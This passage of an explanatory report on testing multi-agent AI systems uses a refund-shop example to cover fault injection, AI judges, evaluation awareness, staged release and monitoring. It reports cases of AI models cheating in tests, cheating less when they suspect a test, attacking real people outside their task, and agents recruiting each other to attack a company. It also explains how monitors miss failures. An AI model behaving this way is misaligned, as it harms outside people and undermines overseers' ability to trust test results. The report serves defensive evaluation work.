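The search ends when no set of faults allowed by the fault model can block every known route. For this outcome, the tester starts with two pairs instead of 44,850. The same reasoning explains why the Flat workflow in Zhou and colleagues' experiments survived many faults after its two paths split but few faults before the split.

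The method was designed for crashes and lost messages in conventional software, where the trace shows what each step depended on. An agent's decision may depend on anything in its context, and the agent may take a different route in the next run, so a tester should repeat each chosen combination of faults several times. The method also doesn't help testers choose which plausible false statements to inject, and these can cause a failure even when every message arrives.

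A model checker can try every combination of the faults that someone wrote into a small specification, but no list of faults covers group behaviour that nobody has thought of. Before July 2026, few testers would have thought to check whether agents in a benchmark would recruit each other to attack an outside company.

Testers also have no agreed way to measure how complete a set of agent tests is. For conventional programs, they can record which lines and branches of code have run. Huo and colleagues report that agent developers rely instead on project-specific judgements, such as which edge cases to include. They suggest measuring the variety of tool sequences, delegation patterns and memory states in the tests. This would show whether the tests are repetitive, but not what else the agents might do.

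*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a statistical method for calculating an upper bound on the chance that the next session will contain a new kind of failure. The bound stays high while new kinds keep appearing and falls after a long stretch without any. Unlike an ordinary confidence bound, it remains valid when testers check it after every session and stop once it is low enough.

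They tried this on about 5,000 recorded sessions of coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. On average, they needed 3,045 sessions to get the bound below 10% at 95% confidence. At 10%, the refund shop could still have up to 10,000 sessions a day with a kind of failure that never appeared in testing. The test sessions must also resemble real ones. If some behaviour appears only when hundreds of agents work together for days, short sessions with four agents won't reveal it, however many the shop runs.

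### How often the oracle is wrong

An ordinary program can reliably check the state of a record. In one of Khan's experiments with S-Bus and two conventional databases, 427,308 conflicting writes led to no corrupted records, which gives an upper bound of about 7 in a million on the rate of corruption per conflict. The bound assumes that the conflicts were independent, although many presumably came from the same runs. It also covers only overwritten or outdated data, not whether a record's contents make sense.

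A language model usually has to judge questions of meaning, such as whether agent B understood A's message or whether the customer received an honest explanation. Khan compared an AI judge with a human annotator on whether an agent had used a particular record. In the 93 cases with a clear yes or no, they agreed 96.8% of the time, which gives a chance-corrected agreement score of 0.93. Under a more lenient scoring, the agreement was 0.69. Agreement between two AI judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, was only 0.46.

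These results suggest that AI judges do well on clear cases and much worse on borderline ones. They come from one question and one human annotator, so they may not apply to refund disputes. Khan separately found that agents sharing one record often contradicted each other, but that finding relied on an AI judge that was not checked against a human annotator.

A judge can also miss failures systematically. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses an AI monitor to look for cheating in its tests. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked its results against examples of cheating that people had identified, but it still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

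If the shop knows how often its judge misses a failure, it can correct for the misses. Suppose the judge catches 70% of the false promises that agents make to customers. After 300 runs without an alarm, the upper bound on the true rate of false promises rises from 1% to 1% / 0.7, or about 1.4%. The correction is small, but the 70% is an average, and the judge may miss one kind of false promise every time. This is more likely if the judge and the agents run on the same model.

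People have to check some of the runs that the judge passed, because reviewing only the alarms would never reveal a missed failure. Li and colleagues build such checks into their method. With an imperfect judge, one version cut the sessions that needed a fully reliable verdict from 3,045 to 896, but raised the total number of sessions to 8,943. This is worthwhile when runs are cheap and expert reviewers are expensive.

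The shop can also reduce what the judge has to check. If an agent has to enter the order number, amount and reason for each refund in separate fields, ordinary code can check them against the order and the refund policy. The judge then only has to check the message to the customer.

### Agents that suspect a test

Even a perfect oracle can check only what the agents do during the test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

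The model could consider that it might be in a test and carry on as usual, so the 96% figure doesn't mean that it behaved differently in that many cases. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) uses the term "evaluation invariance" for how far a model's behaviour stays the same whether or not it believes it is in a test. Anthropic's audit linked test awareness to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts, but cheema complains that Anthropic gave little indication of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

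A small experiment suggests the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying the environment was part of a benchmark. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the findings very tentative, and they come from one environment and one sentence. If they hold more widely, a test that Fable 5.2 recognises as a test could understate its cheating nearly fivefold.

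Test awareness matters less for lost messages than for choices such as exceeding a refund limit or hiding a mistake, which an agent may make differently if it expects someone to be watching. If the provider's confirmation never arrives, believing that this is a test doesn't tell agent A whether the payment went through, and a fencing token works the same way whatever A believes. Suspicion might still make A more careful about checking before it retries, so it could affect the results of tests with live agents.

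Test awareness gives the shop a reason to doubt a pass, but misconduct during a test is still strong evidence, even if the model seems to think that nothing is real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined an incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside its assigned task during an AISI evaluation. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that this would harm real people. They therefore recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment.

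The shop can measure the effect on its platform by running each temptation with and without a hint that it is a test. A large difference would mean the pass rate is weak evidence of how the agents behave in real use. No difference would be reassuring but not conclusive, because the agents may have suspected a test in both versions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. For the most serious misconduct, a limit in the refund tool's code is safer, because it doesn't depend on what the agent believes.

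### Changes after launch

The platform customers use will soon differ from the one the shop tested. The model's developer may replace the model, and the payment provider may change the wording of its replies. Customers may also start sending their own agents to ask for refunds, and the shop cannot control how those agents behave.

A test that worked for one version of a model may be misleading for the next. Without the hint, Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 in peralice's environment, but it responded much more strongly to the hint.

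Most published fault studies, including MAS-FIRE, AgentChaos and TraceFix, used models much less capable than those of December 2026. The failure rates they report are therefore a poor guide to a platform launching now, though a tester can reuse their methods.

From the first day, customers' requests may also differ from the test requests. Kaur shows that a clean test sets no upper limit on failures in use unless the test inputs represent the real ones. Suppose the platform mishandles refunds for gifts, where the person asking isn't the buyer. If the tests include no gifts, even a million clean runs can't show how often the platform will fail in the weeks after Christmas, when many people return gifts.

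Kaur also compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so this difference doesn't show that the test prompts are bad imitations of attacks.

If the shop knows how the mix of requests will change, it can adjust the test results to match. Li and colleagues weight each result by its request type's share of real use divided by its share of the tests. If gifts make up 2% of test requests and 20% of January requests, a new kind of failure in a gift request counts ten times. The adjustment can't help with types of request that the tests leave out.

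After other changes, the shop has to test again. A new model requires new runs with live agents, but tests with scripted stand-ins remain valid if the surrounding software and tools stay the same. A change to a tool or prompt can affect both kinds of test.

Testing only the final version can also be too late. Apollo Research has an interest in the matter because it evaluates AI models and is trying to work more closely inside the companies that build them. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), it argues that the problem behind the July attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on the controls around a model. The refund shop should therefore test its agents before it first gives them access to real accounts, even if only its own staff will be using them.

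### Releasing the platform in stages

A staged release gives the shop far more runs than it could afford in testing, while limiting the damage if something goes wrong. Suppose the platform has passed 300 independent, representative tests. The shop starts with 1% of its 100,000 daily sessions and moves to the next stage after three days without a failure:

| Share of traffic | Sessions a day | Upper bound at the start | Failures a day at that rate | Upper bound after three clean days |
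|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 0.01% |
| 100% | 100,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 0.001% |

If the shop had launched for everyone at once, the same tests would have allowed 1,000 failures on the first day.

If a failure occurs, the shop has to fix the cause and start the stage again. It shouldn't just repeat the stage until three days happen to be clean. A platform that fails once in 1,000 sessions has about a 5% chance of getting through the first stage on each attempt, so with enough attempts it will eventually pass by luck.

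Human approval can make a stage look better than it is. If an employee checks every refund and rejects the bad ones, the clean record partly reflects the employee's work, as *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out. The shop should count what the agents proposed, including the refunds the employee rejected.

Small stages are also less likely to reveal emergent failures. At 1% of traffic, each session overlaps with about one-hundredth as many others, so agents will rarely change the same daily total at once. The failure rate per session could therefore rise as traffic grows, which the table doesn't account for. The shop can reduce this problem by running fewer agents in the early stages, so that each is as busy as it will be after the full launch. It should still test the full number of agents in a sandbox.

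In a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, Reid and colleagues recommend this gradual approach, with stages that slowly increase exposure to possible harm. They advise combining evidence from simulations, observation of the system, benchmarks and deliberate attacks, because none is reliable enough alone.

Singapore's governance framework for AI agents advises organisations to limit agents' autonomy and access in advance, require human approval at important points, and use technical controls such as baseline testing throughout an agent's life, according to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new model AI governance framework for agentic AI*. Global Biz Outlook's *Singapore Strengthens AI Governance with New Agentic AI Framework Update* reports that version 1.5, released on 20 May 2026 after consultation with more than 60 organisations, addresses risks from multiple agents.

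Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI sets out general practices, so testers have to decide for themselves how many runs and which faults are enough. The country's digital ministry, MDDI, said in its announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, that more specific guidelines for testing agent applications were in development.

### Monitoring the live platform

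Staged release works only if the shop notices failures. Huo and colleagues advise setting up alerts for unusual tool sequences and repeated failed steps, having experts read a sample of runs, and linking customers' complaints to the agents' logs. The shop should also compare its records with the provider's payments every day.

Monitoring the agents' reasoning and intentions is harder. In its *Technical primer* (2026), AISI warns that many techniques are new and their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. If a shop launches with weak tests and relies on monitoring to catch misconduct, its monitor may become less effective with each new model.

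A monitor that raises no alarms is also hard to interpret. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor that checked a live agent system every day for plausible but wrong output. It raised no alarms in 12 days, and people found no failures of that kind either. The trial showed that the monitor didn't raise frequent false alarms, but not whether it would catch a real failure or how often its alarms would be correct.

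The refund shop can check its monitor by planting a known error in the live platform, such as a test order whose record reads "refunded" although the provider has paid nothing. If no alarm follows, the shop shouldn't take a day without alarms as evidence that no errors occurred.
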